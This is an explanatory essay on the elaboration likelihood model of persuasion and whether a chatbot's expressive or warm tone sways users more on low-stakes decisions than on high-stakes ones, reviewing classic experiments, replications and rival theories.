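# Expressive tone in AI advice and the elaboration likelihood model: does tone sway people more when little is at stake?

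## The elaboration likelihood model and what it predicts about tone

An AI chatbot can give the same advice in more than one tone. If someone asks which of two rucksacks to buy, it might answer, "The second one is the better choice. It weighs 400 grams less and has a longer warranty." It might also open with "Ooh, a new rucksack, how exciting!" and close with "Have a wonderful trip!" These additions are examples of expressive tone, which is wording that puts feeling, personality or force into advice without changing the recommendation or reasons. Now suppose the same person asks which of two mortgages to sign, and the chatbot answers in one of these tones. Is the cheerful version more likely to persuade them, and does it make more difference for the rucksack or for the mortgage?

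The elaboration likelihood model is a theory of persuasion that the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). According to the model, people who care little about an issue rely more on surface features of a message, and people who care a lot rely more on its reasons. If the model is right, the cheerful tone should sway people more about the rucksack than about the mortgage. Few experiments have tested this idea on AI advice, and their results are mixed.

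The question has some practical importance because users can now easily change a chatbot's tone. In December 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use, after some of them had complained about the tone of its latest release (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, 2025). Each control can be set to More, Default or Less. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates them with sample answers to a request for job interview tips. The warmer sample opens with "You've got this", while the cooler one reads like a checklist. The cooler sample also recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, which the warmer one leaves out, so anyone comparing how people responded to the two would be comparing different advice as well as different tones.

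By June 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Some use them to help diagnose themselves, and nearly all who turn to chatbots about their health find the information helpful, as Yam (2026) reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in roughly 6% of about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, users sought advice on what they personally should do. Health made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and money 11%. The questions ranged from how to talk to a crush to medication doses, infant care and immigration, and a company that sets a default tone sets it for all of them.

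### Elaboration and the two routes

By the 1970s, researchers had found that attributing a message to an expert sometimes made it more persuasive, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made it less persuasive. Results for most other variables were similarly inconsistent. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that much of this inconsistency could be explained by elaboration, which is how much a person thinks about the arguments in a message that bear on the issue. Elaboration runs along a continuum, from giving the arguments no thought to scrutinising every one and integrating it into existing beliefs. Their example is a speech by the US Treasury Secretary in favour of a tax reform. One listener goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks their own taxes under the new rules, while another backs the plan because the Secretary seems credible.

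The listener in the library takes what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, where attitudes change because people weigh the merits of the arguments. The other takes the peripheral route, where a simple cue or association changes attitudes without people weighing the arguments. A peripheral cue is any feature of a message or its source that can shift an attitude in this way, such as a famous endorser. It can work through feeling, when a pleasant mood makes people like whatever the message recommends, or through a quick inference, such as "experts are usually right". With the rucksack, "How exciting!" might put the buyer in a good mood, or the buyer might reason that someone this friendly means well.

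A person can put in mental effort without elaborating. Petty and Cacioppo compare a student who knows the material in a multiple-choice exam with one who doesn't and guesses from the pattern of answers ("c" has come up twice already, so try "b"). The guesser may be thinking quite hard, but about exams in general rather than the question. Similarly, someone who spends ten minutes wondering whether to trust a chirpy chatbot, and no time on the product's weight or warranty, is still on the peripheral route.

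People take the central route, thinking carefully about a message's arguments, only when they are both motivated and able to do so. They are more motivated when the issue is personally relevant or when they are responsible for the outcome, and some people enjoy thinking more than others. Their ability depends on what they already know, whether the message is comprehensible and whether anything distracts them while they read it.

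On Petty and Cacioppo's account, people who are motivated to judge an AI's arguments but lack the ability may have to fall back on cues. A first-time buyer choosing between two mortgages may be in this position. So may some of the people in Anthropic's sample, who told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. High stakes can make people want to think harder without giving them the knowledge to do so. The prediction that tone matters less for the mortgage therefore holds, at best, among people who are able to judge the reasons.

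The model allows tone to have some effect even on careful readers. The persuasion researcher Daniel O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, describes the two routes as convenient extremes on a continuum, with mixtures of both in between. As elaboration rises, cues lose influence and arguments gain it. A finding that a warm tone slightly sways mortgage decisions would therefore be consistent with the model, as long as tone sways decisions about rucksacks more.

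### How long each kind of change lasts

Petty and Cacioppo also claim that attitude change through the central route should last longer, predict behaviour better and resist counterarguments better than change that rests on a cue. This comparison assumes that people heard the same message and changed their minds by the same amount. Someone who weighs arguments has to keep drawing on what they already know about the subject, which connects the new view to that knowledge and makes it easier to recall. Someone who responds to a cue may consult that knowledge once, or not at all. People who remember having thought hard may also hold their conclusion with more confidence. In a later restatement of the model, *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, Petty and Briñol (2008) keep the claim and add that cue-based change can still be very powerful in the short term.

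For advice, the short-term effect is often all that matters. A tone effect measured a minute after advice on which rucksack to buy may be gone a week later, but by then the person has bought one. Repetition can also partly make up for a cue's weakness, which is why Petty and Cacioppo expect advertisers who rely on cues to keep reminding their audience of them. Someone who consults the same cheerful chatbot every day is reminded of the cue each time.

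### A close relative: the heuristic-systematic model

*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) proposed a similar theory at about the same time. It distinguished systematic processing, in which people work through the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a rule of thumb to an easily noticed cue. These correspond closely to the central and peripheral routes. Chaiken and Ledgerwood's handbook chapter, *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, explains that in the resulting heuristic-systematic model, people prefer the least effort that will do but also want a certain degree of confidence in their judgement. They turn to the arguments only if a rule of thumb leaves them less confident than they want to be and they are able to think further. Someone choosing a mortgage presumably wants to be surer than someone choosing a rucksack,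 so this model also predicts more careful thought about the mortgage.

The elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model differ on how cues affect people who are thinking carefully. Chaiken and Ledgerwood write that the two routes in the elaboration likelihood model are mutually exclusive, which is hard to square with the continuum that Petty and Cacioppo describe. O'Keefe locates the disagreement more narrowly, in whether cues must lose influence as elaboration rises. They must in the elaboration likelihood model, but in the heuristic-systematic model this is only one possibility. In that model, careful thought can override a cue that conflicts with the arguments, but a cue that agrees with them can add to their effect, and a cue can affect how people interpret ambiguous arguments.

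When good advice comes in a friendly tone, the cue and the arguments agree. Under Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, tone can then still influence people who are thinking carefully. If experiments found that warmth helped as much with advice about mortgages as with advice about rucksacks, the result would be consistent with Chaiken's model but would count against the prediction that tone matters more when little is at stake.

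### The argument in three premises

The reasoning that leads from the elaboration likelihood model to a prediction about AI advice needs two terms besides those above. Involvement is how far an issue matters personally to the person who receives the message. Stakes are how much can be gained or lost by a decision, whoever gains or loses it. The argument then runs:

1. Peripheral cues count for more when involvement is low.
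2. Low stakes mean low involvement.
3. Expressive tone works as a favourable peripheral cue.

Therefore, expressive tone in AI advice sways people more when stakes are low.

Of the three premises, only the one that cues sway people more when they are less involved comes from the model. Experiments support it, including Chaiken's, in which a likable speaker persuaded only the less involved readers. Applying the model to chatbots requires two more assumptions, that people are more involved when the stakes are higher and that expressive tone acts as a favourable cue, and either could be wrong. A decision with large consequences can matter little to the person making it if somebody else bears them. Tone could also affect persuasion in other ways, since Petty and Briñol list five ways that any feature of a message can do so.

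### The prediction as a formula

Take some outcome that an experimenter can measure, such as the percentage of people who follow the advice. The tone effect at stakes *s*, written T(*s*), is the difference in that outcome between people who get expressive advice and people who get the same advice in neutral wording:

T(*s*) = outcome with expressive advice at stakes *s* − outcome with neutral advice at stakes *s*

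The prediction is then:

T(low) − T(high) > 0

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the size of one factor's effect (tone) depends on the level of another (stakes). Testing it takes at least four groups of people, one for each combination of tone (neutral or expressive) and stakes (low or high). The invented results below show why. The first two columns of percentages give the share of people who follow the advice when the wording is neutral and when it is expressive. The effects are in percentage points.

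| Invented result | Low stakes, neutral → expressive | High stakes, neutral → expressive | T(low) | T(high) | T(low) − T(high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% → 62% | 60% → 64% | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 50% → 62% | 60% → 72% | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| C | 50% → 62% | 60% → 78% | 12 | 18 | −6 |
| D | 50% → 48% | 60% → 50% | −2 | −10 | 8 |

The argument predicts result A. In B, tone matters equally at both levels of stakes, and in C it matters more when stakes are high, which is the opposite of the prediction. The low-stakes numbers are identical in all three, so an experimenter who tested only rucksacks would find a 12-point tone effect each time and couldn't tell A, B and C apart. A large tone effect at low stakes therefore does not confirm the prediction on its own. Result D satisfies the inequality, but only because expressive tone puts people off, and does so more when stakes are high. For tone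 to sway people towards the advice, T(low) must also be above zero.

The formula also doesn't quite match the model's own wording. Petty and Cacioppo write that cues become "relatively more important" as motivation or ability falls, meaning more important relative to arguments. Suppose strong reasons win 20 points more agreement than weak ones at high stakes but only 5 more at low stakes, while expressive tone adds 4 points in both cases. Tone's share of the combined influence rises from a sixth (4 of 24) at high stakes to nearly half (4 of 9) at low stakes, so cues have become relatively more important, as Petty and Cacioppo describe, but T(low) − T(high) is zero. The prediction depends on the stronger claim that the effect of the cue itself shrinks as elaboration grows, which O'Keefe makes in describing the model.

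Finally, a tone effect that is statistically significant at low stakes but not at high stakes does not establish an interaction between tone and stakes. Suppose an experiment with about 300 people in each of its four groups finds a tone effect of 12 points at low stakes and 6 at high stakes. Each effect has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of about 4 points, so only the first is significant by the usual standard. But the difference between the effects is 6 points, with a standard error of nearly 6, so chance could easily have produced it. A ceiling can also make the effect smaller at high stakes. If 97% of people already follow neutrally worded advice about mortgages, expressive wording can add at most 3 points, however little anyone thinks about the reasons.

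## Do simple cues count for more when people care less?

The claim that cues sway people more when people are less involved rests largely on a few experiments from around 1980. In the two best known, Petty and Cacioppo varied involvement, argument quality and a peripheral cue together, so the effects of arguments and cues can be separated. Only the effect of cues is relevant to tone, because the prediction about AI advice depends on cues losing influence as involvement rises.

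### An exam next year or in ten years

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played taped speeches to 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The cover story was that the new chancellor was collecting ideas for policy changes and that the tapes needed rating for broadcast quality. Every tape argued that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. Half the students read that the changes would come the following year, when an exam would affect them, and the other half read that the changes would come in ten years.

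Some tapes gave strong reasons, such as data showing that the exam had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. Others gave weak reasons based on opinion and anecdote, such as the claim that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic position. Both versions had eight arguments and were equally long. This was an improvement on Chaiken's experiment, in which one message had six arguments and the other two, so people could have been impressed by the number of arguments without weighing any of them.

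The cue was the supposed author. Some students were told that the speech drew on a report by a commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and others that the report came from a class at a local high school. The same man read the speech on every tape.

The table shows how favourable students were to the exam afterwards, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). The bottom row gives the effect of the cue.

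| Source of the report | Low involvement, weak arguments | Low involvement, strong arguments | High involvement, weak arguments | High involvement, strong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school class | −0.64 | −0.12 | −0.58 | 0.61 |
| Princeton-chaired commission | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.38 | 0.64 |
| Difference | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

On average, the prestigious source raised agreement by about 0.7 standard deviations among students the exam would not affect and by about 0.1 among those it would. Strong arguments had a larger effect on the affected students, raising their agreement by about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with about 0.3 for the unaffected students.

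Both patterns fit the model, but the evidence for the one about cues is weaker. Petty and colleagues tested each interaction with an F statistic, which compares the variation explained by the experimental conditions with the variation among people in the same condition. A larger F is harder to attribute to chance. F was 6.05 for the interaction of involvement with argument quality and 3.92 for its interaction with expertise. The usual threshold for significance in a sample of this size is about 3.91, so slightly different answers from one or two students could have made the expertise result non-significant. Based on the F value, the effect of expertise was roughly 0.6 standard deviations larger at low involvement than at high involvement, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 1.2.

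The experiment also compared a good source with a poor one, with no neutral source. Eighteen other students, who heard no tape, had an average score of −0.18. Uninvolved students who heard the commission's report were more favourable than these students, but not significantly. Some of the 0.7 may therefore have come from people dismissing a report by schoolchildren. The effect might be smaller when a warm tone is compared with a neutral one.

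Another complication is that the arguments affected how students saw the source. Students rated how qualified the author was on a scale from 1 to 11, giving the commission an average of 6.8 and the high-school class 5.7. The average was 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones, so the arguments affected perceived expertise more than the label did. Similarly, a chatbot that gives good reasons may seem competent whatever its tone.

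### Choosing a free razor

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, tried the same design on a consumer product. In a 1980 study of shampoo advertisements, attractive endorsers had been equally persuasive at both levels of involvement, perhaps because their hair was evidence that the shampoo worked. This time the researchers wanted a cue unrelated to the product's merits, so they chose famous athletes endorsing disposable razors. In a pretest, most people had considered an endorser's fame irrelevant to a razor's quality.

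The 160 students looked through a booklet of twelve advertisements, including one for a fictitious razor called Edge. To make some of them care about Edge, the researchers told them that they could choose a brand of free razor afterwards and that Edge would soon be on sale in their area. They told the others that they could choose a toothpaste instead and that Edge was being tested only on the East Coast. Little was at stake for either group by everyday standards.

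The strong version of the advertisement claimed, among other things, that Edge gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor and had a ribbed handle to prevent slipping. The weak version said the razor "floats in water with a minimum of rust" and was "designed with the bathroom in mind". The endorsers were either a well-known golfer and tennis player or ordinary-looking people from Bakersfield, California. Students then rated the razor from −4 to +4.

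| Endorsers | Low involvement, weak arguments | Low involvement, strong arguments | High involvement, weak arguments | High involvement, strong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary citizens | −0.12 | 0.96 | −1.10 | 1.98 |
| Celebrities | 1.21 | 1.85 | −1.36 | 1.80 |
| Difference | 1.33 | 0.89 | −0.26 | −0.18 |

Celebrities raised the rating by about 1.1 points among students who were getting toothpaste. Among those choosing a razor, ratings were about 0.2 points lower with celebrities, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The interaction between involvement and endorser was statistically significant (F = 5.94). This is the clearest support in either experiment for the premise about cues.

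The celebrities also resemble a warm chatbot more than the Princeton commission does. Students rated the celebrities as more likable than the ordinary citizens (6.1 against 3.6 on an 11-point scale), and likability is much of what warmth conveys. If friendliness works in the same way, it should make advice more persuasive when people barely care about a decision and have little effect when they do care.

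Strong arguments raised uninvolved students' ratings by about 0.9 points, a statistically significant effect and nearly as large as that of the celebrities. Among involved students, strong arguments raised ratings by about 3.1 points. The interaction between involvement and argument quality had an F of 18.47, so here too the evidence that involvement changed the effect was stronger for arguments than for cues. Summaries of the study tend to overstate the contrast between the two groups. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, an online reference article, says that uninvolved participants largely ignored the arguments.

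The celebrity endorsers had no significant effect on whether people said they would buy the razor. Strong arguments raised average purchase intention from 1.68 to 2.23 on a four-point scale, and the increase was larger when involvement was high. Ratings of the razor also predicted purchase intentions less well among uninvolved students (a correlation of 0.36, against 0.59 for involved students), although this difference fell just short of significance. Petty and colleagues take the pattern as support for the idea that attitudes formed through the central route predict behaviour better. A cheerful tone in AI advice could likewise make people think better of a recommended rucksack without making them any more likely to buy it, and an experiment that measured only opinions would not detect this.

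### What later studies tested

Most of the later evidence concerns arguments. According to Simply Psychology, a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter pooled 134 effects and broadly confirmed the model's central prediction, that argument quality matters more when people think more. This result strengthens the half of the model that was already better supported, but leaves open whether cues lose their influence as people think more.

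The best-known failure to replicate also concerned arguments. In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported that strong and weak arguments made more difference to people high in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Many Labs 3, in which researchers at many universities reran ten psychology findings, tried to repeat this with 2,365 participants. Participants still rated strong arguments as better than weak ones, though the gap was much smaller than in the original study. But it was no larger for people who enjoyed thinking (interaction F = 0.13).

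Petty and Cacioppo replied that features of the new procedure might explain the failure to replicate. For example, Many Labs 3 measured need for cognition with six questions, while the original scale had 34. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) then compared the Many Labs 3 procedure with a revised one. They found the original pattern only with the revised one, which suggested that the method had caused the failure.

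Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, checked this by rerunning the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people. The revised procedure again produced the interaction, so the effect does appear to exist, but it was much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had estimated, with an f² of 0.025. This measure divides the variation an effect explains by the variation left unexplained, and researchers conventionally call 0.02 small. The 1983 result has an f² of about 0.2, partly because that study recruited only people with high or low scores. Ebersole and colleagues also found no reliable evidence that the revised procedure did better than the Many Labs 3 one (p = 0.135), but they still recommend the revised procedure, with large samples, for future work.

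These replications compared people who differ in how much they like thinking. They did not vary how much the issue mattered to participants, and none included a peripheral cue. They found an effect the model predicts, but at a fraction of its original size. The interaction between involvement and cues could also be much smaller than originally reported, or absent, and we cannot determine which from replications about arguments.

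Other studies also suggest that cues can persuade people. Petty and colleagues cite two experiments from 1969 and 1970 in which the credibility of a source mattered more when involvement was low. More recently, *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing of health information on social media* pooled 16 estimates from ten papers. Attributing a health claim to an expert made it more persuasive by 0.20 standard deviations on average, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.39. Results varied widely between experiments, and chance explained little of that variation. Differences in involvement might explain some of it, but the analysis did not test this. It compared individual experts with expert groups and found no significant difference.

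An average of 0.20 is far below the 0.7 that the exam study found among uninvolved students. Suppose a cue has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations at low involvement and none at high involvement. An experiment with four equal groups would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that interaction. With 145 people, the chance would be roughly one in ten. If tone has effects of about this size, a small experiment on AI advice that finds no interaction between tone and stakes is weak evidence that none exists. A small experiment that does find one probably overestimates its size, because only an unusually large estimate could have reached significance.

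### Are there really two routes?

The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson argued in 1999 that cues and arguments persuade in the same way. Simply Psychology summarises their alternative, the unimodel, in which people always reason from evidence to a conclusion in if-then steps. Steps such as "if an expert recommends it, it is probably good" and "if the exam raised scores elsewhere, it will raise them here" differ in how much effort they take. Kruglanski and Thompson point out that in the classic experiments the cues were short and simple while the arguments were long and complex, so uninvolved people may have used whatever was easiest to take in.

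The exam study is open to this objection, since students read a brief description of the source and then listened to eight arguments. The razor study is less open to it, because its arguments were five one-line claims that take seconds to read, and they still mattered far more to people who were about to choose a razor. The objection still applies to some extent, since a photograph of a famous golfer is quicker to take in than five lines of text.

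Kruglanski and Thompson also argue that the pattern reverses when a cue is hard to process. If evidence of someone's expertise comes as a résumé several pages long, it sways only people who are thinking carefully. Petty and Cacioppo did not claim that source cues are always peripheral, although Simply Psychology attributes that claim to the model and presents the résumé example as a direct contradiction of it. In the razor paper, Petty and colleagues state that information about a source can persuade through the central route, and give the shampoo endorsers as an example. Defenders of the model make a similar point about a doctor's title, which a patient might use as a shortcut when tired but examine closely before major surgery.

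Kruglanski and Thompson think that many experiments used cues that were less relevant to the judgement than the arguments were, and that the difference between the routes tends to disappear when both are equally relevant. The razor study deliberately used a cue that careful readers would have no reason to consider, so it is a fair test only of irrelevant cues. Whether a chatbot's tone is irrelevant depends on what people infer from it. Someone who thinks a confident tone means the chatbot has good grounds for its advice may give that tone more weight when they think harder.

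The two accounts mostly lead to the same prediction for cheerful wording, which is that it should influence people most when they are making little effort. An exclamation mark or a kind word takes almost no effort to notice and gives no information about which rucksack is better. The predictions differ when the tone itself takes work to understand, as with dry humour. On Kruglanski and Thompson's account, such humour could influence attentive readers more than inattentive ones.

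### What counts as a strong argument?

Another objection is that the experiments define argument quality by its effects. For the exam study, Petty and colleagues chose strong arguments that had produced mainly favourable thoughts in a pretest, and weak ones that had produced mainly counterarguments. It is therefore unsurprising that the strong arguments persuaded people who thought about them. O'Keefe has criticised the definition on these grounds. The definition also doesn't explain why some arguments do better than others.

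*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) therefore uses a standard of argument quality that does not depend on how people react. It draws on a scheme by Schellens and Verhoeven, who sort arguments into types and attach critical questions to each. For example, if someone argues that A is probably true because it would explain B, one question is whether there is any reason to doubt B.

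The circularity is less damaging than it looks, because the pretest does not guarantee the interaction. It shows only how well the arguments do when people consider them. Students with an exam coming up might not consider them more than other students do, and in Many Labs 3 a similar prediction about people who enjoy thinking failed. The researchers also did not choose the Princeton commission or the celebrities by testing which arguments they would make persuasive, so the findings on cues do not depend on the definition.

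The definition does affect what "thinking carefully" means. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, found that the usual strong and weak messages mix how good the promised consequences would be, which they call valence, with how likely they are, which they call strength. In the weak razor advertisement, for example, readers would believe that Edge came in various colours, but few would care. Involved students may have rated the advertisement lower because its benefits were trivial, without considering whether any claim in either advertisement was true.

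Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, varied the two properties separately, along with involvement, and found that texts promising more desirable effects were more persuasive. Someone who cares a great deal about a mortgage and pays close attention to the reasons can therefore still be persuaded by a chatbot that promises large savings on poor evidence, even if a cheerful tone doesn't sway them.

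### Could any result count against the model?

In Petty and Cacioppo's model, the same feature of a message can play several roles. It can be a cue when people think little, be an argument if it bears on the merits, bias people's thoughts, or change how much they think. Simply Psychology describes the criticism that this lets researchers explain almost any outcome by choosing the role afterwards. For example, if a warm tone worked better for mortgages than for rucksacks, researchers could say that mortgage buyers had treated the warmth as evidence of good intentions.

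The charge has more force because experimenters seldom measure elaboration directly. They often infer it from the effect of argument quality, which elaboration is supposed to explain. Neither of the two classic experiments avoids this problem. In the exam study, involvement made no difference to how many arguments students remembered. In the razor study, students listed the thoughts they had while looking at the advertisement, but they listed only 1.18 on average, and involvement had no effect on the number. Petty and colleagues suggest that students were asked too late, after they had seen all twelve advertisements. Involved students remembered the brand name more often (60% against 42%), so they seem to have paid more attention to something, but this doesn't show that they weighed the arguments more carefully.

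The shampoo and razor studies, taken in order, are the best reply to the charge. When the shampoo study gave an unexpected result, Petty and Cacioppo proposed that the endorsers' hair had served as an argument. They came up with this explanation after the fact, but it implied something they could test, that endorsers with no bearing on the product should lose their influence at high involvement. For the razor study, they used a pretest to fix the role of the celebrities, predicted the result and found it. If the celebrities had been just as effective among students choosing a razor, Petty and Cacioppo could not have used hair to explain the result.

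It can be especially hard to tell whether wording is acting as a simple cue or changing how much people think. In another experiment from 1981, which Petty and colleagues describe in the exam paper, rhetorical questions made uninvolved people think more about a message and disrupted the thinking of involved people. If an expressive tone did the same, it would help good advice and harm bad advice when little was at stake, because people would pay more attention to the reasons. An experimenter testing tone as a cue has to rule this out, for example by checking that a warm tone helps weak reasons at least as much as strong ones.

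### Elaboration and AI-written political messages

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used a chatbot to test whether encouraging elaboration makes political messages more persuasive. They ran two experiments in the United States in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to argue against each participant's initial position. Neutral participants could receive a message on either side, but a programming error in the immigration experiment gave them all the pro-immigration side.

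Some participants read a single generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their background and views. Two other groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which the researchers expected to engage them more deeply. GPT-4 argued its case directly with one of these groups, and with the other it used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing their minds. Control groups read or chatted about board games.

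The messages generally shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. The researchers had predicted that both kinds of conversation would work better than either single message, but they did not. Arguing directly over six turns had about the same effect as one generic message. Motivational interviewing was often the least effective and had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. The samples were large enough to detect differences of around two percentage points, so any advantage of conversation was probably small. Argyle and colleagues conclude that influential theories of persuasion may need revising or replacing, but they warn against reading too much into a test of one way of encouraging elaboration.

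The result is weaker evidence against the elaboration likelihood model than this suggests. According to Petty and Cacioppo, more thought makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, and people who disagree with a message may use the extra thought to argue against it. Argyle and colleagues did not compare strong and weak arguments, so they could not tell whether conversation made argument quality matter more. Six turns of chat may also not have prompted much extra thought about the issue. And because the researchers measured attitudes right after the messages, they could not test whether change through the central route lasts longer.

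Their experiments also do not directly show whether cues matter more at low involvement, because they did not vary a cue and tried to keep the tone constant. But part of their method would be useful for testing tone. They had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, summarise the main argument of each AI-written text in one sentence, then compared the summaries. The full texts differed clearly between conditions, while the summaries for each side of an issue largely overlapped. The same check could show whether warm and neutral versions of a chatbot's advice give the same reasons. OpenAI's own sample answers on job interviews do not give the same reasons.

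## Low stakes and low involvement are not the same

The assumption that low stakes mean low involvement resembles an idea that Shelly Chaiken started from and then revised. As a graduate student in 1975, she read a dissertation by Shelley Taylor in which women rated the attractiveness of three men from photographs. Taylor gave some of the women false readings of their bodily reactions, suggesting that they strongly preferred one of the men. Women who expected nothing to come of the ratings went along with the readings, but those who expected to meet one of the men a few weeks later did not, and they seemed to look at the photographs longer and more critically.

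Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe how Chaiken based her dissertation experiment on this contrast between high and low consequences. She later replaced consequences with the broader idea of motivation, and then added capacity, because people must also be able to think carefully. Anyone who expects tone to matter less just because a decision has higher stakes overlooks other sources of motivation and people's capacity to think carefully.

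### Four things that "low stakes" can mean

People who call a decision low-stakes may be thinking of how large its consequences are, who bears them, how much the person deciding cares, or how well that person can judge advice about it. These go together when someone chooses a rucksack, because the consequences are small, most buyers care only mildly, and anyone can see that 400 grams less is an advantage. But a 25-year-old may hardly care which pension fund they choose, even though the choice has large consequences for them. A nurse choosing a dressing may care a great deal about consequences that fall on the patient.

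In the elaboration likelihood model, the size of the consequences and who bears them matter mainly because they can change how much the person cares.

The classic exam and razor experiments varied whether an issue affected people, not how much they had to lose, so they provide little evidence about the size of the stakes. Even if cues do matter less to people whom an issue affects, it is an extrapolation to conclude that they matter less when someone is choosing a mortgage than when choosing a rucksack.

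People can also respond differently to the same issue. Verplanken (1991), in *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, ran a field experiment on the risks of generating electricity from coal on a large scale, with adults of various ages and levels of education. Highly credible sources persuaded people more than less credible ones did, but only among those with a low likelihood of elaboration, which Verplanken defined through involvement and need for cognition. Everyone was considering the same issue, so ranking issues by their stakes could not have predicted this difference. But the result does not show that involvement alone made the difference, since people who enjoy thinking may also know more about energy.

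### Outcomes, values and impressions

People can care about an issue for different reasons, and these affect persuasion differently. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, pooled 38 studies and distinguished three kinds of involvement:

- Outcome-relevant involvement arises when an issue affects goals that people hope to reach fairly soon. The exam and razor studies both used this kind.
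- Value-relevant involvement arises when an issue is linked to people's lasting values, as abortion often is.
- Impression-relevant involvement arises when people expect others to judge them by the opinion they express. Johnson and Eagly put Chaiken's 1980 experiment here, because its involved readers expected to discuss the topic later.

The table gives the average difference in persuasion between highly involved and less involved people, in standard deviations. A positive number means highly involved people changed their minds more.

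| Kind of involvement | Studies | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-relevant | 20 | 0.31 | −0.26 | 0.02 |
| Value-relevant | 15 | −0.28 | −0.58 | −0.48 |
| Impression-relevant | 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that involved people respond more to strong arguments and less to weak ones. Only outcome-relevant involvement produced this pattern. People whose values were at stake were harder to persuade even with strong arguments. The effect of impression-relevant involvement was small, and the estimate comes from only five studies.

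This complicates any comparison between AI advice on different topics. If a warm tone sways people about which film to watch but not about abortion law, they might have thought more carefully about the law, as the elaboration likelihood model would suggest. Or they might have rejected any advice that conflicted with their values, in which case good reasons would have persuaded them no more than a warm tone did. An experimenter who measured only the effect of tone could not tell these explanations apart.

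Petty and Cacioppo replied in 1990 that a single kind of involvement could explain the results for both outcomes and values. They argued that personal relevance makes people think more, but that people with firm opinions and plenty of knowledge may use the extra thought to defend what they already believe. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* had already allowed for such bias. A couple buying their first home want the best mortgage and don't mind which bank offers it, so they can weigh the arguments fairly objectively. Parents deciding whether their children are delinquents find one of the answers threatening, so they are more likely to be biased.

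Johnson and Eagly had acknowledged this possibility in a footnote, but thought it premature to merge the categories without testing it. Their data could not settle the matter because the two kinds of studies also differed in how much people already knew. People knew little or nothing about the issue beforehand in 15 of the 20 studies of outcomes, compared with one of the 15 studies of values. On either account, people can care a great deal about a decision without weighing the advice open-mindedly.

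Even the findings on outcomes varied with who ran the study. In studies by Petty, Cacioppo and researchers whom Johnson and Eagly grouped with them, involvement increased persuasion by 0.56 standard deviations when arguments were strong and reduced it by 0.58 when they were weak. In studies by other researchers, involvement increased persuasion by 0.14 when arguments were strong and 0.01 when they were weak, and neither effect was statistically significant. Johnson and Eagly found no difference in argument strength that could explain this. They suggested that Petty and Cacioppo's group might have made people feel more involved, or might have been less willing to publish weak results.

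Telling people that an issue will affect them may therefore not be enough to make them weigh the arguments. An experimenter who simply chooses a serious topic has even less reason to assume that participants are thinking carefully. Johnson and Eagly also did not analyse whether each kind of involvement weakens the effect of cues such as a source's credibility, because too few studies had varied any one cue.

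People who want to make a good impression can also think a great deal about an issue and still go along with others. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1996 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people expected to discuss a social issue with a partner whose opinion they knew. Beforehand, some read stories about getting along with others, and the rest read stories about finding the right answer. The first group moved much closer to their partner's opinion, even though they listed just as many thoughts about the issue as the second group. Someone who wants to stay on good terms with a friendly chatbot might do the same, although most people presumably care less about a chatbot's approval than a person's.

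### Caring without being able to judge

A patient choosing between two drugs has good reason to think hard about the advice. But the argument for one drug may involve trial results, interactions with other medicines and rates of rare side effects, and the patient may be unable to tell whether these support the recommendation. Like the first-time mortgage buyer, the patient may have to rely on cues. Decisions about medicine, law and borrowing often have large consequences and are also hard for non-experts to judge, so people's ability to judge advice may fall as the stakes rise.

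Ability also depends on how the chatbot presents its reasons. Someone who cannot interpret a clinical trial can still see that a drug that helps 60 people in 100 works better than one that helps 40. If the more effective drug also causes more side effects, the comparison becomes harder, and thinking longer may not settle it.

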